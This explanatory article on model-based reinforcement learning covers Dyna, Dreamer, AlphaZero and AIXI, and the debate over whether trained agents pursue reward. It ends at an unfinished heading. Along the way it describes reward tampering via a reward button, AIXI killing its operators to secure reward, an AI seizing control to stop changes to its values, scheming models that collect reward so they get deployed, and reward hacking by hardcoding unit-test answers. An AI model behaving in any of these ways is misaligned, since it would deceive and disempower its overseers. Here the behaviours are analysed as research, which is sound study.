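# Agents trained in imagination, such as Dreamer, and whether they pursue reward

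## Reward, policies, world models and planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the results. The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Some agents also learn a model of the environment, usually a neural network that predicts what an action will lead to, and do much of their practice inside the model. Researchers call this training in imagination. The best-known example is Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019). The oldest is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in the early 1990s.

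Whether an agent with a world model works out how to get reward and then pursues it depends on when the model is used and what "reward" refers to at that point, so the choice of words matters more here than usual.

### States, rewards and values

In the standard formalism (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*), time runs in discrete steps. At step t the agent is in a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and is in a new state Sₜ₊₁. For a robot on one floor of an office building that must reach its charging dock, the state is its position and battery charge, the actions are moves in four directions, and the designer might set the reward at 1 for the step on which it docks and 0 for every other step. The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. This is difficult for a robot with a camera, because one picture of a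 corridor is not enough to tell which corridor it is, so the robot has to build its state from a history of pictures.

What the agent's designer wants to be large is the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that drives straight to the dock has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 if it starts three moves away and about 0.39 if it starts ten moves away. Discounting gives shorter routes a higher return, even without a separate reward for speed.

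A policy, also called the actor, is the function that maps the current state to an action, or more exactly to a probability for each action, written π(a | s). The value function, or critic, gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from there on:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the place. A square next to the dock has a low value under a policy that tends to drive away from it. Agents rarely know v exactly, so they learn an estimate.

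An example from Sutton and Barto helps distinguish reward from value. A robot that collects empty cans receives a reward of 1 for each can, −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 for going home to recharge. A good policy may still recharge when the battery is low, because recharging leads to a state from which the robot can collect more cans. The value function accounts for those later rewards.

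Sutton and Barto also place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's own casing. They argue that reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This boundary is a convention, and a real robot may well be able to reach the wire that carries the reward signal.

### World models and imagined rollouts

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and usually the reward too. Some models give every possible outcome with its probability; others sample one outcome according to those probabilities and are often much easier to build. The part that predicts reward from a state is called the reward model, and its output is called predicted reward. Not every system learns this part. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues,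 2023) assumes in its formal set-up that the reward function is known and the agent has to learn only how states change. Dreamer learns both, and like any agent with a learned reward model, it contains an estimate of reward that can differ from the reward the environment gives.

Model-free methods learn a policy directly from experience in the environment, without a world model. Model-based methods repeatedly act and store the experience, update the model on it, and use the model to help update the policy.

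An imagined rollout is what the world model and the policy produce when they run together without the environment. It starts from some state, perhaps one the robot was in yesterday. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the reward model predicts the reward for that state. The policy then picks its next action from the predicted state, and this repeats for, say, fifteen steps. If the dock is forty steps away, all fifteen predicted rewards may be close to zero. The critic can then estimate the return beyond the end of the rollout, so a rollout that ends nearer the dock still scores better than one that ends farther away.

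Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so small errors compound. A worse problem, described by Wei and colleagues, is that a policy trained to score well in the model can come to rely on the model's errors. If the world model has a gap in a wall where the real building has none, the route through the gap looks like the best one, and training will favour it. The policy then does well in the model but badly in the real environment, which is called model exploitation.

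### Two uses of a model

Sutton and Barto define planning broadly, as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. By that definition, every agent trained in imagination plans. In ordinary speech, planning means thinking ahead before acting, and many arguments about these agents shift from the broad sense to the ordinary one. Sutton and Barto's textbook makes a distinction that prevents this confusion.

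In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model when it has to choose an action. At a junction, the robot rolls out several continuations, compares their predicted returns and takes the first step of the best one. It repeats this at the next junction. The values it computes apply only to its current state, and it typically discards them afterwards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as examples MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, and PlaNet, Hafner's earlier system for controlling simulated bodies from images.

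In background planning, the agent uses the model between choices to improve a stored policy or value function. The rollouts can start anywhere the robot has been, not just at the junction where it now stands. When the robot has to choose, it evaluates the stored function and moves. Dyna and Dreamer work this way. A system can also do both kinds of planning, by searching ahead at each decision and saving the results.

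Suppose someone moves the dock to the other end of the floor, and the robot's model now has the correct new position. A robot that plans at decision time can head there at its next step, provided its search reaches that far or its value estimates do not mislead it. A robot with a stored policy keeps driving to the old position until further background planning has changed the policy enough. But a robot that must react at once is generally better off with a policy prepared in advance, because it lacks the seconds or minutes that a chess program may have to search before each move.

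Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is better overall. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two in domains that call for fast responses. Classical decision-time planning did worse than classical background planning, but modern decision-time planning could do as well as modern background planning or better, both when the agent learned the model as it went along and when it had to transfer to a changed task.

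The usual definition of decision-time planning in reinforcement learning requires the agent to consult an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a characterization without this requirement, so a network could count as planning if its internal computation predicts and evaluates the consequences of actions, even if nobody gave it a model. The absence of a search procedure in an agent's code is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the agent doesn't search when it acts.

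### Amortization

Someone new to a city plans each journey with a map. After a year she turns left at the bakery without thinking about it. Her later journeys take little effort because she did the map work in the first months. If the council closes the road past the bakery, she will probably still turn left the next morning.

Amortization means doing the optimization during training so that a single pass through a network gives the answer later. Let Ĝ(s, a₀, a₁, …) be the return that the model predicts when the agent starts in state s and takes those actions. A decision-time planner searches at every step for actions that make Ĝ large from the current state s. An amortized planner instead searches during training for network parameters φ such that the policy πᵩ makes the predicted return large on average over many starting states. After training, the agent only has to compute πᵩ(s) to choose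 an action.

Because of the averaging, a network that is too small or trained too briefly to give the best action in every state may choose a worse action than a fresh search would have found. In states unlike any it was trained on, its action has not been optimized at all, and the network returns whatever its parameters happen to give. When the amortized agent acts, it evaluates neither Ĝ nor the reward model, so if an engineer deleted both from the robot's memory after training, the robot would drive exactly as before.

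### Two ways to improve a policy from rollouts

This kind of training changes φ in small steps along the gradient of the expected return J, the direction in parameter space that increases J fastest. There are two standard ways to estimate this gradient from a batch of rollouts.

The score-function gradient treats a rollout as a trial. It makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely in the states where the policy took them, and makes the disappointing ones less likely:

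∇ᵩJ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ᵩ log πᵩ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The last factor is the direction that makes action aₜ more probable. The bracket in front sets the size and sign of the step. Gₜ is the return that followed the action, and the baseline b(sₜ) is the return expected beforehand, usually the critic's estimate. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It needs the returns but no derivative of the environment or the model, so it works equally well on real experience and imagined rollouts. Its weakness is that each trial yields little information. If the robot turned left and docked early, the method makes turning left more likely, but the trial doesn't show what a slightly sharper left would have done.

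The pathwise gradient extracts exactly that, by differentiating through the model. The world model and the reward model are neural networks, so a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the next state, how this would change the states after it, and how the predicted rewards would change in turn:

∇ᵩJ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∂r̂(sₜ₊₁)/∂sₜ₊₁ · dsₜ₊₁/dφ ]

Here r̂ is the reward model, and its derivative is the slope of predicted reward at the imagined state. The other derivative measures how the policy's parameters affect that state, using the chain rule to include their effects through the latest action and all earlier ones. Where the policy or the model involves randomness, the program draws the random numbers separately and holds them fixed, so it can differentiate the rest as an ordinary function. The critic's estimate can stand in for the rewards after the rollout ends,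 and the program differentiates through that estimate too.

A pathwise gradient indicates how to adjust every action in the rollout, while a score-function gradient uses only how well the sampled actions turned out. The pathwise method therefore depends on the model's slopes as well as its predictions. If the reward is exactly 1 at the dock and 0 everywhere else, the true slope is zero almost everywhere, and the method has a useful gradient only because learned reward models and critics tend to smooth the edge.

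In both formulas, reward determines how φ changes. The policy πᵩ takes a state and returns an action, so reward is not one of its inputs.

### What "optimizing reward" can mean

Sutton and Barto write, "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This is true of many systems on one reading, but quite possibly false of them on another.

The claim that an agent pursues reward can describe how it was trained. Both gradients push the policy parameters φ toward a higher expected return, so training raises reward, or predicted reward if the rollouts are imagined. The finished robot might still be a simple table that lists which way to turn on each square.

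The claim that an agent pursues reward can describe what the agent computes as it runs. A decision-time planner that compares rollouts by their predicted return is working out which action yields the most reward according to its model. A stored policy doesn't have to make this calculation, even if it was trained with the same model.

Saying that an agent pursues reward can also describe what it would choose if it could get reward without doing the task. For example, a button in the corridor might send the robot's learning system a reward of 1 without the robot docking. Pressing it would be reward tampering, which means obtaining reward by interfering with the process that produces the signal instead of doing the task. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward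 without the task over the task without reward. His example is a choice between receiving reward without eating pizza and eating pizza without receiving reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce such agents.

Since his definition is about choices, it does not require the agent to search for reward or represent it. A robot whose table of turns always leads to the button would qualify. A robot that searches at every step might not, because it maximizes the output of its reward model. If every reward in its experience came from docking, the reward model may assign a high number to being docked and nothing to the button, and the search will take the robot past the button to the dock. If the reward model had learned to predict the signal itself, the same search would stop at the button. Evidence that an agent searches over predicted reward, or that training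 increased its reward, is therefore not enough to determine what it would do in the corridor.

Agents trained in imagination, such as Dreamer, may plan toward reward when they act, or they may carry out a policy that reward and planning already shaped during training. Which of these they do determines whether Turner's argument applies to them or their world models exempt them from it.

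## The argument that agents do not pursue reward, and its exception for planners

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues against a belief he held through his doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, that a capable agent trained on reward will end up wanting reward. He claims that trained agents will not come to value their reward signal above everything else. He expects capable agents to care about reward a little, as some people do, but not as their main motive. He also argues that people misdescribe reward when they treat it as a statement of how good an outcome is, because its role in training is to change the network.

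### What reward does to a network

When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, which researchers call credit assignment. Those thoughts might have been that the shop is close and that the evening would be fun. Neither is about reward, so strengthening them only makes the person go for pizza more readily. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought, and with enough repetition the person might come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can happen, but he thinks the most direct route to it requires an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward, and he sees no reason to expect most agents to start that way.

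Turner renames reward the "cognition-updater" to remove the word's pleasant associations. He describes a person who trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever helps the AI do this, such as a routine that grabs any trash near the centre of its view. Eventually the AI learns what the button does. On Turner's account, pressing the button itself would only strengthen its tendency to press it, and nothing in its training has taught it to want that. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, because an AI that steers toward clean rooms can foresee that it would stop cleaning them once it had reinforced itself for pressing. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the AI might still take control of the button to prevent anyone from changing its values, in which case it would be seeking power rather than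 reward.

The example depends on Turner's assumption that the AI has learned routines for handling trash and judges the button by the aims those routines serve. If the AI instead chose whichever available action it predicted would bring the most signal, it would press the button as soon as its predictions were accurate, whatever its earlier training had strengthened. The argument can't cover such a planner, and Turner doesn't claim that it does.

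Turner corrected one step in November 2022. He had originally written that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which is not true in general for policy gradients. The score-function gradient raises the probability of a rewarded action through whichever parameters raise it fastest. If the agent grabbed the trash by a lucky random draw, the update may not strengthen the computation that produced the grab. Turner now writes only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This claim is easier to defend, but it weakens the argument against reward-seeking because it no longer implies that training can build only on thoughts the agent already had. In a footnote, he relies instead on the idea that networks learn most easily by building on what they have already learned.

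### Convergence and selection

Two general arguments suggest that training must produce reward optimizers anyway. One of them appeals to convergence theorems, which state conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach an optimal policy. An optimal policy collects reward wherever it can get it, including from a button. Turner illustrates this with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with one value per state and repeatedly recalculates each entry from the states that can follow it:

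v(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here s′ is the state to which action a leads. Suppose the office robot has a dock one move away, worth 1, and a button twenty moves away, worth 1,000. At first, moving towards the dock has the higher value in the table. With each pass over the table, the button's value spreads one move further. After twenty passes it reaches the robot's square, where with γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.9¹⁹ × 1,000, or about 135, so the robot heads for the button. Turner's example is a drug on the other side of the world, which you set off to take after enough passes.

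Most people don't, and Turner explains this by arguing that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world. To meet them, an agent that learns from experience would have to try every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon drive down a stairwell. Sensible agents therefore leave most things untried, and the theorems don't guarantee that they will find rewards they never sampled. This explanation seems right for an agent that learns only from its own actions in the world. It is less convincing for an agent with a world model, which can safely try far more in imagined rollouts than it could in a real building. For places it has never visited, though, it can learn only from the reward model's estimates.

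The other argument is that training selects for high reward, so it must produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that this inference is invalid as it stands, because evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who aim at genetic fitness. More specifically, he supposes that during training the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that aims at reward and one that aims at red objects behave identically in every training episode and get the same reward.

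This is correct, but it isn't evidence against reward-seeking either, since training that cannot favour a reward-seeker also cannot select against it. The correlates also hold only while the training tasks are similar. If the goal is red in one maze and blue in the next, and the task after that is to write a sonnet, then neither colour nor mazes stay correlated with reward, and soon the rewarded episodes have little in common except the reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-focused cognition from many tasks at once, while each task strengthens its own habits only narrowly.

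### How later work revised the selection argument

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe training as a process that gives more influence to the computations in a network that lead to rewarded behaviour. They then ask which motives would gain the most influence. One candidate is seeking reward. Another is scheming, in which the agent has a different long-term goal and collects reward so that developers will keep and deploy it. A combination of narrower motives can do equally well if each handles the cases it fits. All of these can produce the same behaviour in training, as Turner's point about correlates suggests, but Mallen and Shlegeris conclude more cautiously that the motive a network ends up with depends on things that reward does not settle, such as which motive is simplest to represent and what the network had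 learned beforehand. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds the major reservation that the model leaves out changes an AI makes to its own motives by reflecting on them, which might turn out to be the main cause of the motives it has.

Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect general reward-seeking reasoning rather than a patchwork of habits. When a new kind of task comes up in training, the agent has no habit tailored to it, so training reinforces a computation that works out what will earn reward. This advantage mostly disappears if developers use only a handful of reward functions, because one habit per reward function is enough. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy mathematical model of this idea, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. The boundary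 between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the initial probability of such reasoning and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The toy model can't be used to locate that boundary for a real system, but it does suggest that an agent which starts from random weights and learns one task with one reward function, like a robot that learns to dock, is unlikely to develop reward-seeking reasoning.

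Turner revised his view in December 2025. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to form early in training to become an agent's main motive, and that agents have no concept of reward that early. He withdrew the argument because language models have already been trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He also denies that "reward hacking" by language models refutes his view. A model that writes the expected answers to a unit test into its code has found a solution that earns reward but is unwanted by its developers, which is different from pursuing the reward signal itself.

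Agents with world models are an odd case for the argument he withdrew. They read nothing about reward, but if they have a reward model, it learns to predict reward from the start of training, so the agent has something like a concept of reward early on. Whether that concept affects behaviour depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### AIXI and the note of September 2023

AIXI is the clearest case of an agent that chooses by reward, and Turner exempts it explicitly. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, defined it around 2000 as an ideal of what an agent could do with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program q that could be generating its experience and keeps those that reproduce everything it has observed so far. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so simpler explanations count for more. A plan π is a rule for what to do after every possible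 observation, and its value is

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π)

where the sum runs over the remaining programs and R(q, π) is the total reward that the plan would bring, up to some horizon, if q were the true one. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan and then does the whole calculation again.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever produce their next output. By definition, AIXI receives reward as a number with each observation and chooses the plan with the highest expected total, however that plan obtains it. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and supply itself with reward forever, unless someone gave it something like a constant reward function. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the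 limit.

In 2023 the pseudonymous essayist gwern asked Turner, in a comment thread, in what sense a tree search fails to optimize reward. Turner answered that such algorithms do optimize it. He checked his essay, found that it never clearly stated its scope, and on 18 September added a note that it addresses the model-free policy gradient setting, including REINFORCE and PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a later method, related to REINFORCE, that limits how much one update can change the policy.

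Turner has since said that only the essay's analysis is limited to the model-free case, and that its lesson goes further. He rejects the reading, easily taken from the note, that the claim has no bearing on agents with models. This fits the 2022 text, where he says he had considered a few model-based set-ups and thought the key lessons would hold, although the set-up would affect which values an agent develops. But the essay does not work through any of those set-ups. For an agent trained in imagination, it offers a conclusion and an analogy with PPO, and someone still has to check whether the argument's steps hold.

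### The dispute over AlphaZero

Turner counts a system as optimizing reward if most of its optimization power comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. AIXI meets this standard, but he says AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, does not. He and gwern disagree most sharply about AlphaZero.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of the result. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many continuations from the current position. In each position s, the search takes the move a with the largest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). Q is the average value of the positions reached so far after that move, and u is a bonus for moves that the network rates as promising and the search has seldom tried. The value of a new position is the network's estimate, or the actual result if the game is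 over. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games.

Turner's argument rests on the network's estimates at the ends of these lines. Past reinforcement shaped those estimates, so they could reflect something that used to go with winning, such as capturing pieces, and the search would then favor moves that lead to it. He also notes that AlphaZero still plays extremely well without the search, and he concludes that most of the optimization does not come from the search.

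Gwern replies that the network's mistakes matter less as the search goes deeper, and in the limit not at all, because more of the search's lines end in finished games, where the value is the true reward. He argues that the network is only a cache, which stores answers so that the search doesn't have to work them out again, and that adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes. As evidence, he cites programs with tree search, which give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, because the reward depends on the result and not on the margin.

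In practice, search stops far short of the limit this argument relies on. A typical Go position offers about 250 moves, so looking at every possibility ten moves ahead would mean examining roughly 10²⁴ lines of play. AlphaZero examines a tiny fraction of them, and in the opening nearly all of those end at positions where the only available value is the network's estimate. Convergence on true reward also requires an accurate model. AlphaZero has one because its programmers gave it the rules of the game. An agent that learns its model from experience could learn a wrong one, such as a model that shows a gap in a solid wall, and then even unlimited search could converge on a route through that gap.

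The behaviour of Go programs doesn't settle the question either. Programs that relied on tree search alone gave up points to make a win safer, but Turner agrees that pure search on reward optimizes reward. AlphaZero's network learned its estimates from wins and losses, so it should also favour a safe narrow win, even with the search switched off.

The network is also only loosely comparable to a cache. In ordinary software, a cache returns exactly what the original function returned, and a well-made program discards an entry when the underlying data change. A neural network gives an approximate answer for every position, including positions unlike any in its training, and nothing marks its answers as out of date. Only further training keeps them consistent with the search. If someone reversed the reward after training had stopped, so that the loser got it, AlphaZero with search would still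 play the opening to win, because its moves there depend on the network's old estimates. It would start playing to lose once enough of its search lines reached finished games. Without search, it would play to win until the end.

Gwern allows for this elsewhere, writing that the process that trained a system may no longer exist or may be too slow to matter, and that the learned behaviour can then operate independently of that process indefinitely. He also mentions chess endgame databases, which play perfectly although they contain nothing of the model that produced them.

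A different problem with Turner's criterion is that he doesn't say how to measure optimization power. He appeals to the network's strength without search, but that shows how much of the search's work the network has learned to do, not what the two together aim at. When training begins, AlphaZero's network is random, so anything useful has to come from the search. By this criterion, the program would start out as an optimizer of reward and stop being one as it got better at the game.

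In Go, an agent that pursues winning looks the same as one that pursues reward, because winning and getting the reward are the same event. Telling them apart would require a way to get the reward without winning. AlphaZero's model contains only a board and the rules, so its search cannot produce a plan to corrupt the machine that records the results. Gwern can therefore be right that AlphaZero optimizes reward as a function of the final position, while Turner is right that it does not pursue the reward signal.

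### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), Beren Millidge proposes terms that make it easier to give a mixed answer. He contrasts amortized optimizers with direct ones, which work out a solution when they need it, as a decision-time planner does. For direct optimizers, he writes, reward is "very much the optimization target". Amortized agents repeat and generalize behaviour that led to reward in the past. He describes AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as having a core of direct optimization that makes heavy use of amortization. That description seems better than either side's verdict on AlphaZero.

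More computing power also affects the two kinds differently. It brings a direct optimizer closer to the best solution, but it brings an amortized one closer to the best model of the solutions in its training data, which may not include the best solution. A direct optimizer can therefore suddenly do something unlike anything it has done before, because a deeper search found it. How an amortized agent acts in a new situation depends on how well its network generalizes.

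That contrast assumes a fixed dataset. One reader objected that an agent with unlimited computing power would use it to gather more experience until its data covered every outcome. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a summary of Millidge's post by another writer, adds that direct optimization can improve the data from which an amortized function learns. Both points are relevant to world models, which can generate new rollouts for as long as they are run.

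Millidge also matches direct and amortized optimization to the older division between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. He writes that model-free methods are amortized and that model-based methods typically plan at each step. PlaNet and MuZero do plan at each step, but Dreamer, which is also model-based, does not.

### Where a policy trained in imagination falls

Turner's note excludes agents like Dreamer because they are not model-free. By his own criterion, though, such an agent does not optimize reward, because it does not search its model when it acts. Gwern's reply would treat the policy as a cache of answers from planning. But AlphaZero keeps searching alongside its network during play, while Dreamer has no such search to correct a cached answer. The reply applies only while background planning continues. In Millidge's terms, the agent is amortized even though it is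 model-based.

The label "model-based" is therefore little help in deciding whether Turner's argument covers a particular agent. Three questions about how the agent works are more useful. Agents range from AIXI at one extreme to a policy trained with REINFORCE on real experience at the other.

When it acts, AIXI computes the expected reward of every plan, whereas a policy trained with REINFORCE or in imagination computes an action from a state. A network might still learn to search without being programmed to, though Millidge thought this difficult for non-recurrent networks, which make a single pass of fixed length and carry no memory from one step to the next. A commenter called him overconfident about what such a search requires. Gwern argues that a recurrent network can learn to adjust to changed rewards as it runs, even if it was trained with plain REINFORCE.

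Which quantity does the training step raise? With REINFORCE in the real building, it is the reward that the environment pays. In imagination it is predicted return. Turner's point about correlates then applies to the predictions. Training selects for predicted reward and equally for whatever goes with it in the model, and that includes the model's mistakes. If the reward model gives a high number to a patch of carpet in the same colour as the dock, the policy learns to drive to the carpet, although nobody ever paid it for doing so. (AIXI has no training step, so the question doesn't arise for it.)

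Agents differ in what must happen before a change in reward changes their behaviour. Suppose the building manager now wants the robot to wait by the lift, and gives reward there instead of at the dock. AIXI would change its plan as soon as its observations made the new arrangement more likely than the old one. The REINFORCE robot has to come across the lift, collect the new reward and go through many updates. For a robot trained in imagination, the reward model has to learn about the reward at the lift, either from real visits or from an engineer's edit. Enough imagined rollouts then have to retrain the policy, which may require no further real trips. If its designers have switched off training, the robot keeps driving to the dock even if its model predicts the new reward perfectly.

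Researchers are starting to test a version of this last question in language models. A model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore trains models on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards. In an agent with a separate reward model, an engineer can make the corresponding change directly by altering the predicted reward without changing the policy's parameters.

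## Dyna: learning from simulated experience

Dyna is small enough that one can change its predicted reward and trace the effects by hand. Sutton (1990) introduced two versions, Dyna-PI and Dyna-Q, in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*. Both learn a world model while they act and use it to generate extra experience. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes execution as fully reactive, because no planning comes between perceiving a state and acting on it. It describes learning as "compiling planning results" into the agent's reactions, a process now called amortization.

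In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton says that Dyna does "execution-time planning", a phrase that can mislead modern readers. He means that the agent plans in the background while it acts in the world, not that it searches before each choice.

### One update rule for real and simulated steps

Dyna-Q keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state and action. The number estimates the return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the loop in its simplest form, for a world in which the same action in the same state always has the same result:

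1. In state s, take the action with the highest Q-value, or now and then a random one.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and update the table: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].
3. Record in the model that action a in state s led to r and s′.
4. Repeat n times: pick a state the agent has been in and an action it has taken there, both at random, look up r and s′ in the model, and apply the update from step 2.

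The bracket in step 2 is the difference between a new estimate of the return and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. Without steps 3 and 4, the loop is Q-learning, a model-free method that Christopher Watkins developed in 1989.

Planning and learning therefore use the same update rule and differ only in where r and s′ come from. Q-values don't record which source an update came from, so reward predicted by the model shapes the agent's later choices just as reward from the environment does. Turner's description of reward as something that changes the agent applies to both kinds of step.

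When a Dyna-Q agent acts, it compares returns stored in a table, which it could not do with only a list of turns. The agent does not consult the model or its recorded rewards at that point, so its choice is only as current as the last update to the current state's row.

### Four squares and a goal

Suppose squares A, B, C and D lie in a row, with a goal after D. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. For now the only action is to move forward. The discount rate is 0.9 and the table starts at zero. The learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old number with the reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next square.

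The agent walks from A to the goal once. The updates at A, B and C change nothing, because the next square is still worth 0. The last step gives D the value 1. The model now holds all four transitions, so the agent can keep learning without moving. An update at C gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, one at B gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and one at A gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Q-learning without a model would need three more walks to reach the same values.

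The order of the updates matters, because if the agent had updated A first, then B, then C, only C would have changed. Dyna-Q picks transitions at random, so with four to choose from, it needs an average of twelve draws to update C, B and A in that order. A later refinement, prioritized sweeping, works backward from states whose values have just changed. Sutton and Barto report that it often finds the best route through a maze five to ten times faster than Dyna-Q.

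Now add a side exit at A that pays 0.5 and ends the episode. The agent has tried it and knows its value, but forward is worth 0.729, so it goes forward. An engineer then opens the model and sets the reward for reaching the goal to 0. The agent stands at A and makes model updates in the best possible order:

| Square just updated | Value of D | Value of C | Value of B | Forward at A | Choice at A |
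|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | forward |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | forward |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 | forward |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | forward |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | side exit |

For three updates, the agent would still go forward even though going forward is worthless according to the model. In a corridor where the agent can also turn back, the old values fall more slowly, because D can still be valued for leading back to C, and C for leading on to D.

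A decision-time planner with the same model would take the exit immediately if it searched four steps ahead. If it searched three steps and then used the stored value of D, it would go forward, because that value is still 1. AlphaZero's search depends on stored estimates in the same way.

### How much planning speeds up learning

Sutton and Barto tested the loop on a maze with 47 open squares and a reward of 1 at the goal. The first episode took about 1,700 steps regardless of how much planning the agent did, because it had nothing to plan with yet. An agent that did no planning needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With five planning steps for each real step, it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three. The non-planning agent was the slowest even though Sutton and Barto had chosen the learning and exploration rates that suited it best.

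Halfway through the second episode, the agent without planning had learned only the last step before the goal. The agent with fifty planning steps was still near the start, but its updates had already spread value back from the goal across much of the maze. Sutton found the same pattern in 1990 with Dyna-AHC, a version that, much like Dreamer, stores its policy and value function separately. With a hundred simulated steps for each real one, it generally followed the best route by its fourth trip.

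These numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of planning, because one-step Q-learning passes value back by only one square per visit. The textbook points out in an exercise that a method with longer updates would do better. In the row of four squares, an agent that waited for the end of the episode and credited every square with the return that followed would have given A the value 0.729 after one walk, without a model. A model adds more when useful pieces of experience lie in different episodes. If one walk went from A to C and then strayed, and another reached the goal from C, planning can join the two.

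### When the model is wrong

Dyna-Q's model can become outdated, and two mazes show that it matters whether the model is then too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the blocking maze, the agent learns a short path, which the experimenter closes after 1,000 steps while opening a longer one elsewhere. The model is now too optimistic because it still shows the short path as open. The agent heads for that path, finds a wall, records it in the model and replans. In Sutton's 1990 experiments, Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. Dyna-AHC received almost no reward for the remaining 2,000 steps, probably because its separate policy favored the old route so strongly that the agent rarely tried anything else.

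In the shortcut maze, the model has the opposite error. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opens and the old one stays open. Ordinary Dyna-Q never switched to the shorter path. Its model still had a wall where the gap now was, so each planning step reinforced the longer path, and more planning made the agent less likely to discover the gap.

Dyna-Q+ corrects this by paying the agent for curiosity. If it has not tried an action for τ time steps, the planning updates add a bonus to the reward in the model:

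r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. Dyna-Q+ also plans with actions it has never tried, which its model initially treats as earning nothing and leaving the agent where it is. The bonus for a neglected corner travels back through the table like any other reward, and the agent will make a long trip to test it. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. It also earned slightly less than the other agents before the shortcut opened, and Sutton expected it to do worse than plain Dyna-Q eventually in any world that never changes.

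This bonus exists only in simulated experience, but it leads the agent to travel across the real maze. Dyna-Q+ is therefore an early and deliberate example of an agent trained toward predicted reward where predicted and real reward differ.

An agent corrects its model's optimistic errors only if it keeps acting in the world and updating the model. An agent trained inside a fixed model can learn to exploit those errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent for the video game Doom did.

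### Is simulated experience more than memory?

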